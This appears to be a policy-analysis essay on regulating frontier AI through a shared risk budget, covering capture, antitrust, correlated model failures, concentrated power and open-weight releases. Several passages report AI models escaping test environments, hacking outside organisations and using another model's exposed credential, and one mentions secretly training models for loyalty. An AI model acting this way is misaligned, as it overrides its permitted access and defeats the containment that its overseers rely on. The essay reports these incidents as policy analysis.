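One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines and had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938. An industry can lose this kind of protection, but in this case it took forty years. Congress ended the board's control over entry in 1978, although most airlines wanted to keep it.

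AI companies would have an extra advantage because they employ many of the people who understand frontier models best. A regulator would have to hire those people, rely on their tests, or ask their employers for access. Suppose the regulator must choose between two ways of estimating risk. The first relies only on tests and puts an incumbent and a newcomer at 0.2% each. The second also counts years of safe operation and puts the incumbent at 0.15% and the newcomer at 0.25%. Both methods are defensible, but the second makes it harder for the newcomer to fit within the budget. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the regulator chose the second method for scientific reasons or because incumbents recommended it.

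### What the public loses when nobody new can enter

*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) reviews research on how competition affects innovation. Large companies spend more on research but tend to improve existing products, while smaller ones have more reason to introduce products that disrupt the market. AT&T's telephone monopoly helped pay for Bell Labs, one of the most inventive laboratories of the twentieth century. But AT&T chose not to sell some of its inventions, including the answering machine and the speakerphone, because it feared they would hurt its existing business. In 1956, an antitrust settlement forced the company to license more than 7,800 patents for free. Follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%, and small and medium-sized companies produced a significant part of it.

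The example doesn't entirely favour the critics, since monopoly profits paid for some of the inventions. Corrigan also cites a study in which competition increases innovation up to a point and then reduces it. Nobody knows whether adding a sixth frontier developer would increase innovation or reduce it.

Defenders of open-weight models add that much of the loss would fall on people outside the AI industry. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) points out that developers had already shared 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. If the best models stay closed, it argues, everyone has to "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". The commentary recommends that governments permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if good evidence shows an unacceptable risk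 that they can't reduce by less burdensome means, such as better controls on the ingredients of weapons.

A fixed budget would fail that standard. It could block a release based on a very uncertain estimate, and it could do so because of risks other developers had already created.

The commentary also assumed that the best models gave malicious users only a negligible advantage. That assumption was hard to maintain a year later. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment in July 2026 and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

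A ceiling also leaves out the benefits an entrant would bring. If a catastrophe would cost $16 trillion, the estimate for COVID-19 used earlier, a developer with a 0.2% yearly risk has an expected cost of $32 billion a year. Suppose a sixth developer with that risk would bring the public $50 billion a year in lower prices and better products. Keeping it out would cost the public $18 billion a year on average. If it would bring only $10 billion a year, because customers could get much the same thing from the other five, keeping it out would save $22 billion a year on average. If the budget were already full, the regulator would refuse it in both cases. But this argument applies only to entrants with very large benefits, and fewer would qualify if the catastrophe could be much worse than COVID-19.

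### The dispute over AI regulation in 2026

The argument about capture became a public dispute in 2026. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that called for binding regulation modelled on aviation safety. Models above a training-compute threshold would need independent testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk, subject to protections against political favouritism. Amodei did not propose a limit on the number of developers or a separate rule for open-weight models, but he wanted developers of advanced models to protect their weights, which would be hard to reconcile with publishing them.

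Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's essay would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance. Eric Miller, a technology adviser, made that case in July in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He compared the plan to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones. He described the first pillar of Amodei's programme as "open-source restrictions", but Amodei's essay contains none, though blocking powers could affect open models more often because users can remove their safeguards. Miller also worried about the cost for a ten-person start-up, but the compute threshold would exempt such a company unless it trained a very large model.

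On 24 July, the day Miller's article appeared, a group of technology companies published an open letter defending open-weight models. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just come close to the best American models at a much lower price, and the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese developers. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort behind the letter. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), as the letter was titled, had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Google and OpenAI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that both companies mostly offer closed models.

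The signatories argued that open weights let more organisations build on advanced AI, increase competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but thought relying on a few closed models was also dangerous. Outsiders can't examine those models, they argued, and a failure in one could affect many users. They asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions.

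Anthropic didn't sign, which led David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI, and others to accuse it of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good, and said that a ban on American companies using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition without stopping criminals.

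Amodei instead asked for tighter controls on chip exports, action against companies that train models on a rival's outputs on an industrial scale, and safety tests for all models, open or closed, except the less capable ones. He agreed with much of the letter but doubted that wide access would always help defenders more than attackers. For example, AI might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccination campaign would take years.

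The quarrel resumed in August, when another investor, Gavin Baker, said he had heard that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that Amodei had said this. Sacks repeated his claim that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture. Amodei replied that regulation could help or hurt small companies depending on what it required, and that Anthropic tried to propose rules that would slow the leaders down. Sacks then accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are known for long queues. He predicted that models would wait for approval while Chinese developers went ahead. More broadly, he argued that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

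Kahn sided with Amodei, observing that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though large chains probably find it easier to comply with food safety rules. That is a fair reply to Sacks's complaint about testing, but a full risk budget would be more like a cap on the number of restaurants than a food safety rule. New York City has capped its number of taxis since 1937 through transferable licences called medallions. It issued hardly any new ones for decades, and by 2014 one could sell for more than $1 million.

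On 30 November, Amodei outlined principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They covered risk assessments, independent tests, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, a limit on how fast AI could be used to improve itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that the government could also stop a company from training a model. To control the pace, Amodei had considered capping the compute used for research but now preferred to block any model that passed a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Each developer would have to meet that test separately, regardless of how many other developers there were.

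Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. He argued that large developers could absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sold a single family of models, but that the system would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei wrote the principles for frontier models, so their effect on custom models would depend on how a law defined the frontier.

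On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something closer to a common ceiling, with shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers could pass those limits only after proving that their safeguards work. But the limits would apply to capability rather than total risk, and nobody would divide them among developers.

### Which objections apply to a risk budget

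None of the proposals in the 2026 dispute was a divided risk budget, and some of the criticisms would be much stronger against a budget than against a testing rule.

| Objection | Under a testing rule | Under a full risk budget |
|---|---|---|
| Small companies can't afford to comply | They pay for tests unless someone exempts or subsidises them | They may also have to pay for a share |
| Approval takes too long | A developer waits for its own test results | It may also wait for a competitor to reduce its risk |
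| Officials could favour certain companies | A published pass mark limits their discretion | They decide how to divide something valuable |
| Open-weight models would disappear | The government blocks those that fail | It may also refuse some that would have passed |
| The rules would burden custom models | The effect depends on which models need testing | The effect depends on how much risk the models add together |

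A fixed budget changes the objection about open models the most. Amodei could deny wanting to ban them because, under his proposal, any model that passed the tests could be released. A regulator with a full budget couldn't promise that. If the limit were 1% and the total had already reached it, the regulator would have to refuse a release that added 0.02% until someone else reduced their share of the risk by that much, even if 0.02% would have been acceptable on its own.

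A fixed budget would also increase the risk of favouritism. If an official wrongly passes one company's model in a safety test, a competitor's model can still pass, but under a budget, giving developer A an extra 0.05% leaves 0.05% less for everyone else. Auctions would reduce officials' discretion over who gets a share, but not over the risk estimates that determine how large a share each company needs.

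### Evidence that AI companies influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen said that companies influence policy through agenda-setting, or affecting which problems policymakers discuss and how they think about them. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned the industry's influence on academic research, and nine mentioned its control over information. The study did not measure how much companies had changed particular laws.

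The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation with the wrong priorities. Sacks and Miller fear strict rules that only large companies can meet, which is almost the opposite problem.

A more recent case fits the experts' concern better. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and thought it might even make it legally harder to prevent dangerous releases. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does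 Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and argues that it misses the main criticism.

In August, critics accused Anthropic of seeking rules too strict for its rivals, and in October, others accused it of drafting rules that were too weak. Neither accusation proves what Anthropic intended, but the draft shows that a developer can supply lawmakers with the text of a law that would regulate it.

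Under a risk budget, companies could benefit from both kinds of capture at once. Incumbents could lobby for lenient tests of their own models, then argue that their resulting shares of the budget left no room for anyone else. Old coal boilers similarly had both a guaranteed place and a weaker standard.

### Compliance costs and firm size

Sacks's argument about fixed costs has some support from other industries, though the smallest companies aren't always the worst affected. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2022), Trebbi and Zhang estimated that American employers spent an average of 1.34% of their wage bills on following government rules between 2002 and 2014. The percentage was highest for workplaces with around 500 employees. One likely reason is that many rules exempt smaller employers, while larger ones can spread the cost over more staff.

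The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in 2018, offers a comparison from the technology industry. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the outside suppliers that websites use for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop smaller suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

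Janssen, Kesler and colleagues estimated in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that the GDPR also led about a third of the apps in Google's app store to leave and halved the number of new ones. These were mostly small products that cost little to make, so the figures can't predict how many frontier AI developers a risk budget would deter.

Estimates of compliance costs by firm size don't seem to exist for frontier AI. If meeting the rules cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $65 billion a year in August, but 25% of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $200 million. But a start-up that wants to train a frontier model may already need to spend billions on computing, so another $50 million probably won't decide whether it enters the market. Fixed costs are a more serious problem for companies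 that adapt existing models, which are the ones Sacks mentioned in November.

The cost of a share of the risk budget could matter more to a frontier entrant than the cost of compliance. In the trading example, F had to pay $270 million for its permits even though its models were safer than the incumbents'.

### Exempting small developers

Amodei answered the charge of capture by saying that Anthropic had favoured rules with exemptions for smaller companies. Some exemptions depended on a company's revenue or training spending, and others covered models less capable than the best. If the leaders have to pay for tests and a smaller competitor does not, the rules put the leaders at a disadvantage.

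Such an exemption helps a company most while it stays small. AI Frontiers' commentary calls the thresholds a "regulatory cliff" because a developer faces all the obligations at once when its models become capable enough. A start-up building a medical chatbot might never reach that point, but one trying to catch up with Anthropic would.

Another problem with a risk budget is that a company's size can be a poor guide to the danger it poses. Suppose a company with 30 employees downloads a powerful open-weight model, removes its safeguards, and trains it to hack better. If this poses a 0.2% risk, the company uses as much of the budget as any of the five incumbents. A regulator that exempted it because of its low revenue would let total risk rise to about 1.19%. To keep the total at 1%, the regulator would have to cut other developers' shares by the same amount, so the exemption would in effect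 give the company a free share of the budget.

Exemptions based on low risk would work better. Out of a 1% budget, the regulator could reserve 0.05 percentage points for all minor developers together and divide the other 0.95 equally among the five large ones, at 0.19 each. If a typical minor developer posed a risk of 0.0001%, the reserve would cover 500 of them, and none would need its own share. This would answer much of Sacks's objection about custom models. But the regulator would need a cheap way to confirm that a model qualified for the exemption, or the tests would become a burden on minor developers.

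A regulator could also reduce a small company's costs without ignoring its risk. For example, it could charge frontier developers a fee in proportion to their revenue and use the money to pay for newcomers' tests. A 0.1% fee on revenue of $65 billion would raise $65 million a year, enough to cover the $50 million of compliance costs in the earlier example. Amodei's reply therefore answers the complaint about fixed costs, but a capable newcomer would still be excluded if the risk budget had no room left.

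### When developers divide the budget themselves

Developers might try to agree on shares without waiting for a government. In the United States, this could violate the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. Courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to divide a market or limit output as illegal without weighing its effects.

An agreement to divide risk could look very similar. Suppose the five incumbents agree to stay at or below 0.2% each. To comply, A postpones a new model and B stops serving some of its customers. All five also refuse to sell computing power to a sixth company because no share is left for it. Customers end up with fewer products and one fewer supplier, as they might if the companies had divided the market directly.

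The companies would say they had acted to improve safety. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that antitrust law doesn't let competitors justify such a rule by claiming that competition is harmful. An agreement to use the same test for dangerous abilities would probably be much easier to defend, because each developer could still decide for itself what to build and sell.

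This question reached the courts in 2026. On 12 September, Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Sacks replied that they didn't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). A single company can slow down without breaking antitrust law, but it risks falling behind competitors that don't slow down.

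Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. The plaintiffs claimed that this could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their case on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. To win, the plaintiffs would have to prove an actual agreement, and public support for the same idea from several executives is not enough by itself.

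AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration calls the request "moat-digging", according to Law360 (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether safety cooperation needs special protection or whether existing law can already distinguish it from collusion.

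A government mandate would be legally cleaner than an exemption and could solve most of the antitrust problem, but capture would remain a problem. If Congress set a ceiling and told an agency to assign the shares, a developer that stayed within its share would be obeying the law and would need no agreement with its competitors. Developers could still lobby for larger shares, because antitrust law generally protects attempts to influence the government, even when the aim is to hurt a competitor.

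An exemption would let the companies negotiate the shares among themselves. It would remove the legal check on incumbents when they had the most to gain from excluding a newcomer. Congress could limit this danger by requiring an independent agency to approve every division of the budget.

Much would then depend on who ran the agency. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board made up mostly of practising dentists had told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. The Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from antitrust law, because the state had not actively supervised it. A federal AI agency would have a different legal status, but if employees of the five incumbents decided whether a sixth developer received a share, they would have the same conflict of interest as the dentists.

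## Whether another developer raises total risk, and by how much

Five companies at 0.2% each fill a 1% risk budget. A sixth at 0.2% adds the full 0.2 percentage points only if its risk is entirely separate from the others' and its arrival doesn't change theirs. If it would mostly fail in the same ways and at the same time as the other five, it adds less, and if its arrival makes them safer, it could even lower the total. Incumbents who wanted to keep it out could cite the simple sum of 1.2%, which ignores both possibilities. Cutting shares or requiring offsets makes sense only if entry raises total risk by enough to matter, and whether it does is the first point on which supporters and critics of a fixed budget disagree.

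### When one flaw defeats everyone's safeguards

Suppose every developer uses the same technique to make its models refuse dangerous requests, and someone finds a way around it. Everyone's safeguards fail at once, and it hardly matters whether there are five developers or six. Let c be the probability that a shared flaw like this causes a catastrophe within the period. Let q be the probability that any one developer causes a catastrophe for separate reasons, such as a careless employee or a badly configured server. With n developers, total risk is

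R = c + (1 − c)(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

The part after the plus sign is the usual formula for independent developers, multiplied by the probability that the shared flaw has not already caused a catastrophe.

If c and q are both 0.1%, each developer on its own poses a risk of about 0.2%, as in the running example. Yet five of them together pose about 0.60%, because the shared 0.1% counts only once. A sixth adds about 0.1 points. The table shows other ways to split the same 0.2%:

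| Shared risk (c) | Separate risk (q) | Total with five | Total with six | Added by the sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% | 0.996% | 1.19% | 0.198 points |
| 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.797% | 0.946% | 0.149 points |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.599% | 0.698% | 0.099 points |
| 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.399% | 0.449% | 0.050 points |
| 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | none |

If c and q were both 0.1%, a regulator could admit nine developers without the total risk passing 1%. If the nine developers' risks were instead fully independent, the total would be about 1.79%, so the regulator would need good evidence that the risks overlap before relying on that overlap.

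The regulator would also have to decide whose share should cover c, the risk from the common flaw. Deducting c from every developer's share would count the same risk several times, while deducting it only from the first developer's would do so without holding the others responsible. The regulator could instead subtract c from the total risk limit before dividing the rest. With c at 0.1%, each of five developers could then pose a separate risk of about 0.18%, and each of six about 0.15%.

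Total risk can be high even if the sixth developer adds little to it. If c were 0.9% and q only 0.02%, five developers would already fill the 1% budget. The sixth would add 0.02 points, but turning away all but one developer would still leave a risk of 0.92%, so only fixing the shared flaw would help much. A shared failure could also do more damage than a separate one, because no developer would have unaffected models to help with the response.

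### Evidence that developers fail together

Nobody can measure c directly, but AI models from different companies make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors move together perfectly. Likely reasons include overlapping training data, similar designs and similar methods of training on human feedback. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If dangerous failures follow the same pattern, the shared part of the risk may grow as AI improves.

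Using several models to check one another therefore helps less than one might expect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) presents a way to tell which models are likely to fail together. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than separately, which indicates shared structure. On each of ten other question sets, pairs with less shared structure chose the same wrong answers less often, though the association was modest. They argue that the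 number of companies is a poor guide to whether the companies' models will fail independently.

A newcomer that copies existing methods may therefore add little separate risk, while one with an original approach may bring new flaws. But the newcomer with an original approach would also be more likely to have a working model after a failure shared by the other developers, a benefit the formula leaves out.

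These studies concern wrong answers and faulty programs, which may have little to do with catastrophes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of AI insurance, lists flaws closer to the ones a regulator would worry about, including safeguard bypasses that work on many models, poisoned training data, and weaknesses in software standards that most AI agents use.

Developers that use the same supplier can also share a flaw. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (August 2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all accessed the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests by one company, Irregular. The developers blamed a misconfiguration in Irregular's test setup. Another developer using Irregular would have faced the same mistake, so its entry might have added little to the chance of an incident but more to the damage.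 ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* warns against treating all of that summer's incidents as one failure, because some OpenAI models had escaped a different environment through a previously unknown vulnerability.

Developers can also make one another's failures worse, which the formula doesn't include. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models, in a separate test by the British government, used a login credential that another company's model had left exposed. Five developers form ten pairs that could interact this way, and six form fifteen. If each pair added 0.005 percentage points to total risk, the sixth developer would add 0.025 percentage points through its interactions alone. Simple addition can therefore underestimate total risk as well as overestimate it.

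### When the risk is already very high

A newcomer's contribution can also shrink when developers' risks are independent but very large. In one example from the online debate about marginal risk, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and only a 10% chance of making that AI safe. The first developer to build one determines the outcome, because a safe AI would prevent the others from building a dangerous one.

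The chance that at least one of the three builds such an AI is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Multiplying by the 90% chance that it is unsafe gives an 89.28% chance of catastrophe. The same calculation works for other numbers of developers:

| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
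| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |
| 4 | 99.84% | 89.86% | 0.58 points |

The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points to the risk because at least one of the other two would probably have built the AI anyway. But refusing the third developer would still leave an 86.4% chance of catastrophe, and no sensible risk limit would allow even the first developer to continue. When each developer is unlikely to build the AI, their risks barely overlap. If each had a 1% chance, the first would add 0.9 points and the third 0.88.

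The result also depends on the assumption that a safe AI would stop later dangerous ones. If *any* unsafe AI of that power caused a catastrophe, a third developer would raise the risk from 92.2% to 97.8%, about twice the increase under that assumption.

Under the original assumption, a careful newcomer could make everyone safer. Suppose the third developer had a 50% chance of making its AI safe. It would be first about a third of the time, and its entry would lower the chance of catastrophe from 86.4% to about 76%. It would need only about a 19% chance of making its AI safe to avoid raising total risk. But the newcomer helps only if it finishes before a less careful developer, and it might have to rush to do that.

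### What else changes when a developer arrives

A newcomer with weak safeguards can add much more risk than its size suggests. If it has 2% of AI users but is the only company whose model will help with a weapon, it may attract most of the people who want that help.

Entry can also reduce risk elsewhere. Some users may switch from a more dangerous product to the newcomer's, or other companies may adopt a safety technique the newcomer discovered. If six developers have equal separate risks and all adopt the technique, it has to cut each developer's risk by about a sixth to offset the risk the sixth developer adds. With eleven developers, the required cut is only about an eleventh. But a regulator should credit the newcomer only with discoveries that nobody else would have made at about the same time. Some researchers can also work on safety without building a frontier model.

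Competition affects how carefully the other developers behave. In the calibrated cases reported in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), racing causes total risk to rise as the number of developers grows, even when each of them slows down. Competitors may also examine one another's models for flaws and publish safety research to look responsible. They have a stronger reason to sell safer products if customers can tell which ones are safer.

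Here is how these effects might combine for a sixth developer, F, with invented numbers:

| Effect | Change in total risk |
|---|---|
| F's own separate risk | +0.10 points |
| Users leave B's less safe models for F's | −0.03 points |
| The other five adopt F's safety technique | −0.05 points |
| The other five release models sooner to keep up | +0.04 points |
| Net effect | +0.06 points |

If F's technique reduced the others' risk by 0.15 points instead of 0.05, total risk would fall by 0.04 points. A regulator that looked only at F's own risk would wrongly conclude that F raised the total.

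### How much safety practice differs

Whether newcomers are likely to be more dangerous than incumbents depends on how much developers' safety practices differ. The table combines scores for their written frameworks, from *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, with grades for their wider practices, from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts assigned the grades, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points.

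| Developer | Framework score, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | No published framework | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No published framework | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | 16% | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No published framework | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | No published framework | F (0.33) |

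The framework assessment also covered seven companies that the index did not. G42 scored 24%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. G42 came third overall, but SaferAI, which produced the assessment, had helped write G42's framework. The scores measure what companies promise, and a company can act carefully while promising little, or break its promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised to share.

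The three companies with failing grades are the youngest of the nine, all founded in 2023. But Anthropic, the next youngest, was founded in 2021 and has the highest grade. Nine companies are too few to show that newcomers are usually worse, especially when they also differ in how much money they have, where they are located and how their leaders view risk.

Established companies also vary a lot in how well they protect their models against misuse, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compared four of them. Their practices can change quickly. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The Future of Life Institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

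A regulator would therefore do better to test each newcomer and keep testing incumbents than to assume that newcomers are worse. But it could not use any of these scores as the q in the formula, because a developer with twice another's score does not necessarily pose half the risk.

### Fewer developers and more concentrated power

Keeping out newcomers could create a different danger by giving the remaining developers more power. In the extreme case, the West would have only one project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, examines whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work.

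One project would reduce racing between Western companies, but China might speed up in response. Thieves would have fewer targets, although the remaining one would be more valuable and might attract stronger attacks. Forethought considers both effects unclear overall. It is more confident that power would become more concentrated, for several reasons:

- No competing project would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose abuses.
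- Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI.
- The project would probably work more closely with the US government, so neither could check the other as independently.

If there were a single AI project, a small group could at worst use its AI to take permanent control of a country. The group might secretly train the models to be loyal to it, and fewer outsiders would be able to detect this. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, but it says this is very uncertain.

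Critics replied that if one dangerous AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, every extra project is another chance to build it. They also argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest, since thieves need to steal from just one. Defenders of having several projects answered that the US government could probably protect a handful of them well. They added that a single project, if poorly managed, would have no better-run competitor to overtake it.

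Much of the disagreement depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% and acknowledges that many people put it higher. If an AI is likely to escape everyone's control, it matters less which people were supposed to control it, but developers' own power becomes a bigger concern if they can control it.

Forethought also suggests a compromise in which one project trains and tests the basic models while several companies adapt and sell them. That could reduce dangerous duplication without giving one company all the customers, but Forethought doubts that written limits would restrain a project once it became very powerful. *AGI and World Government*, a later Forethought essay, argues that the case for a coalition of democratic countries to lead the first project to build AGI, under a temporary agreement, is stronger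 because that project might become a world government. A single project could then answer to several governments.

### Whether the budget would count concentrated power

A budget that covered only accidents and misuse would not count the risk that someone uses AI to seize power. Suppose five developers together pose a 1% risk of catastrophic accidents or misuse, and the separate chance of a seizure of power is 0.1%. Reducing the five developers to one would lower the risk from accidents and misuse to 0.2%, and the regulator would report an 80% improvement. But if the chance of a seizure of power rose above about 0.9%, total risk would be higher than before.

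The company thresholds that the Future of Life Institute compared in late 2025 also omitted the risk that a developer itself seizes power, though they covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control.

A regulator could add the risk of a seizure of power to the budget, but it would be hard to divide into shares. This risk depends on how far ahead the largest developer is and who can challenge that developer, so a newcomer might lower it. If F added 0.1 points of other risk but reduced the chance of a seizure of power by 0.05 points, the regulator would have to count both. Estimates of that reduction would probably be even less reliable than estimates of biological risk.

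Another option is to leave concentrated power out of the budget and set a separate rule for it, such as a minimum of four independent developers. The two limits could conflict if only three developers fitted under the 1% ceiling. The regulator could then require all three to become safer to make room for a fourth, which would be easier to justify than cutting their shares just to benefit the newcomer.

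### Measurements that would settle the question

The most useful test would measure how much of a newcomer's weakness the incumbents already share. Suppose testers try the same 1,000 attacks on A's models and F's, and 100 succeed against each. If the failures were independent, about ten attacks would work on both, so about 90 would work on F's models but not A's. If 80 work on both, F adds 20 attacks that didn't already work on A's. A regulator would have to repeat this for all the developers and list the suppliers, training data and software they share.

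The tests would also have to use the same units. In late 2025, xAI's limit for biological and chemical risks was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, while Meta asked whether a model could uniquely enable a particular kind of attack. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced an index that tests models from many companies in the same way, measuring how often they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index could help compare safeguards against misuse, but it doesn't measure accidents inside a company or convert refusal rates into probabilities of catastrophe.

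To measure substitution, a regulator would need to know which products F's users had left, and especially where people went after a company banned them for misuse. OpenAI already publishes regular reports on malicious uses it has stopped. If every developer reported such cases in the same way, the regulator could see whether F was drawing dangerous users away from weaker products or attracting them to its own.

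F's effect on its competitors would be harder to isolate. The regulator could check whether incumbents' testing periods changed after F arrived, and whether they adopted its safety techniques. But AI would have improved in the meantime, which might change incumbents' behaviour anyway. Every frontier developer would face the same newcomer, so the regulator would lack the kind of unaffected comparison group that Becker and Henderson had in their pollution study.

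To monitor concentrated power, the regulator could track how much of the available computing power the largest developer controls, how far its best model is ahead of the next one, and how many outside groups can inspect it. Those figures would show whether F made the industry less concentrated, but not how likely anyone was to abuse the power that remained.

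## How to charge an open-weight release that cannot be withdrawn

If a regulator underestimates the risk from a new developer, it can later order that developer to add safeguards or switch off its models. Neither order would work for published weights, because other people already have copies. A release approved in 2026 may still use part of the risk budget in 2030. Supporters and critics of a fixed budget therefore also disagree about how much of it an open-weight release should use and for how long.

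### Why a hosted model is easier to charge

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can reduce the model's risk whenever the company's share of the risk limit shrinks, and the regulator can check whether it has. When the company launches a new model, it can retire the old one and reuse the same share. Five developers with shares of 0.2% each could replace their models every year for a decade without total risk exceeding 1%.

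A company that publishes weights loses these options permanently, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. A small amount of further training can often undo that training, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which they wrote for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave a similar warning when it assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

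Leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection, because nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned. But users can still give the model the missing information while it is running. Websites that distribute models can check who downloads them, but they can't delete the copies people already have.

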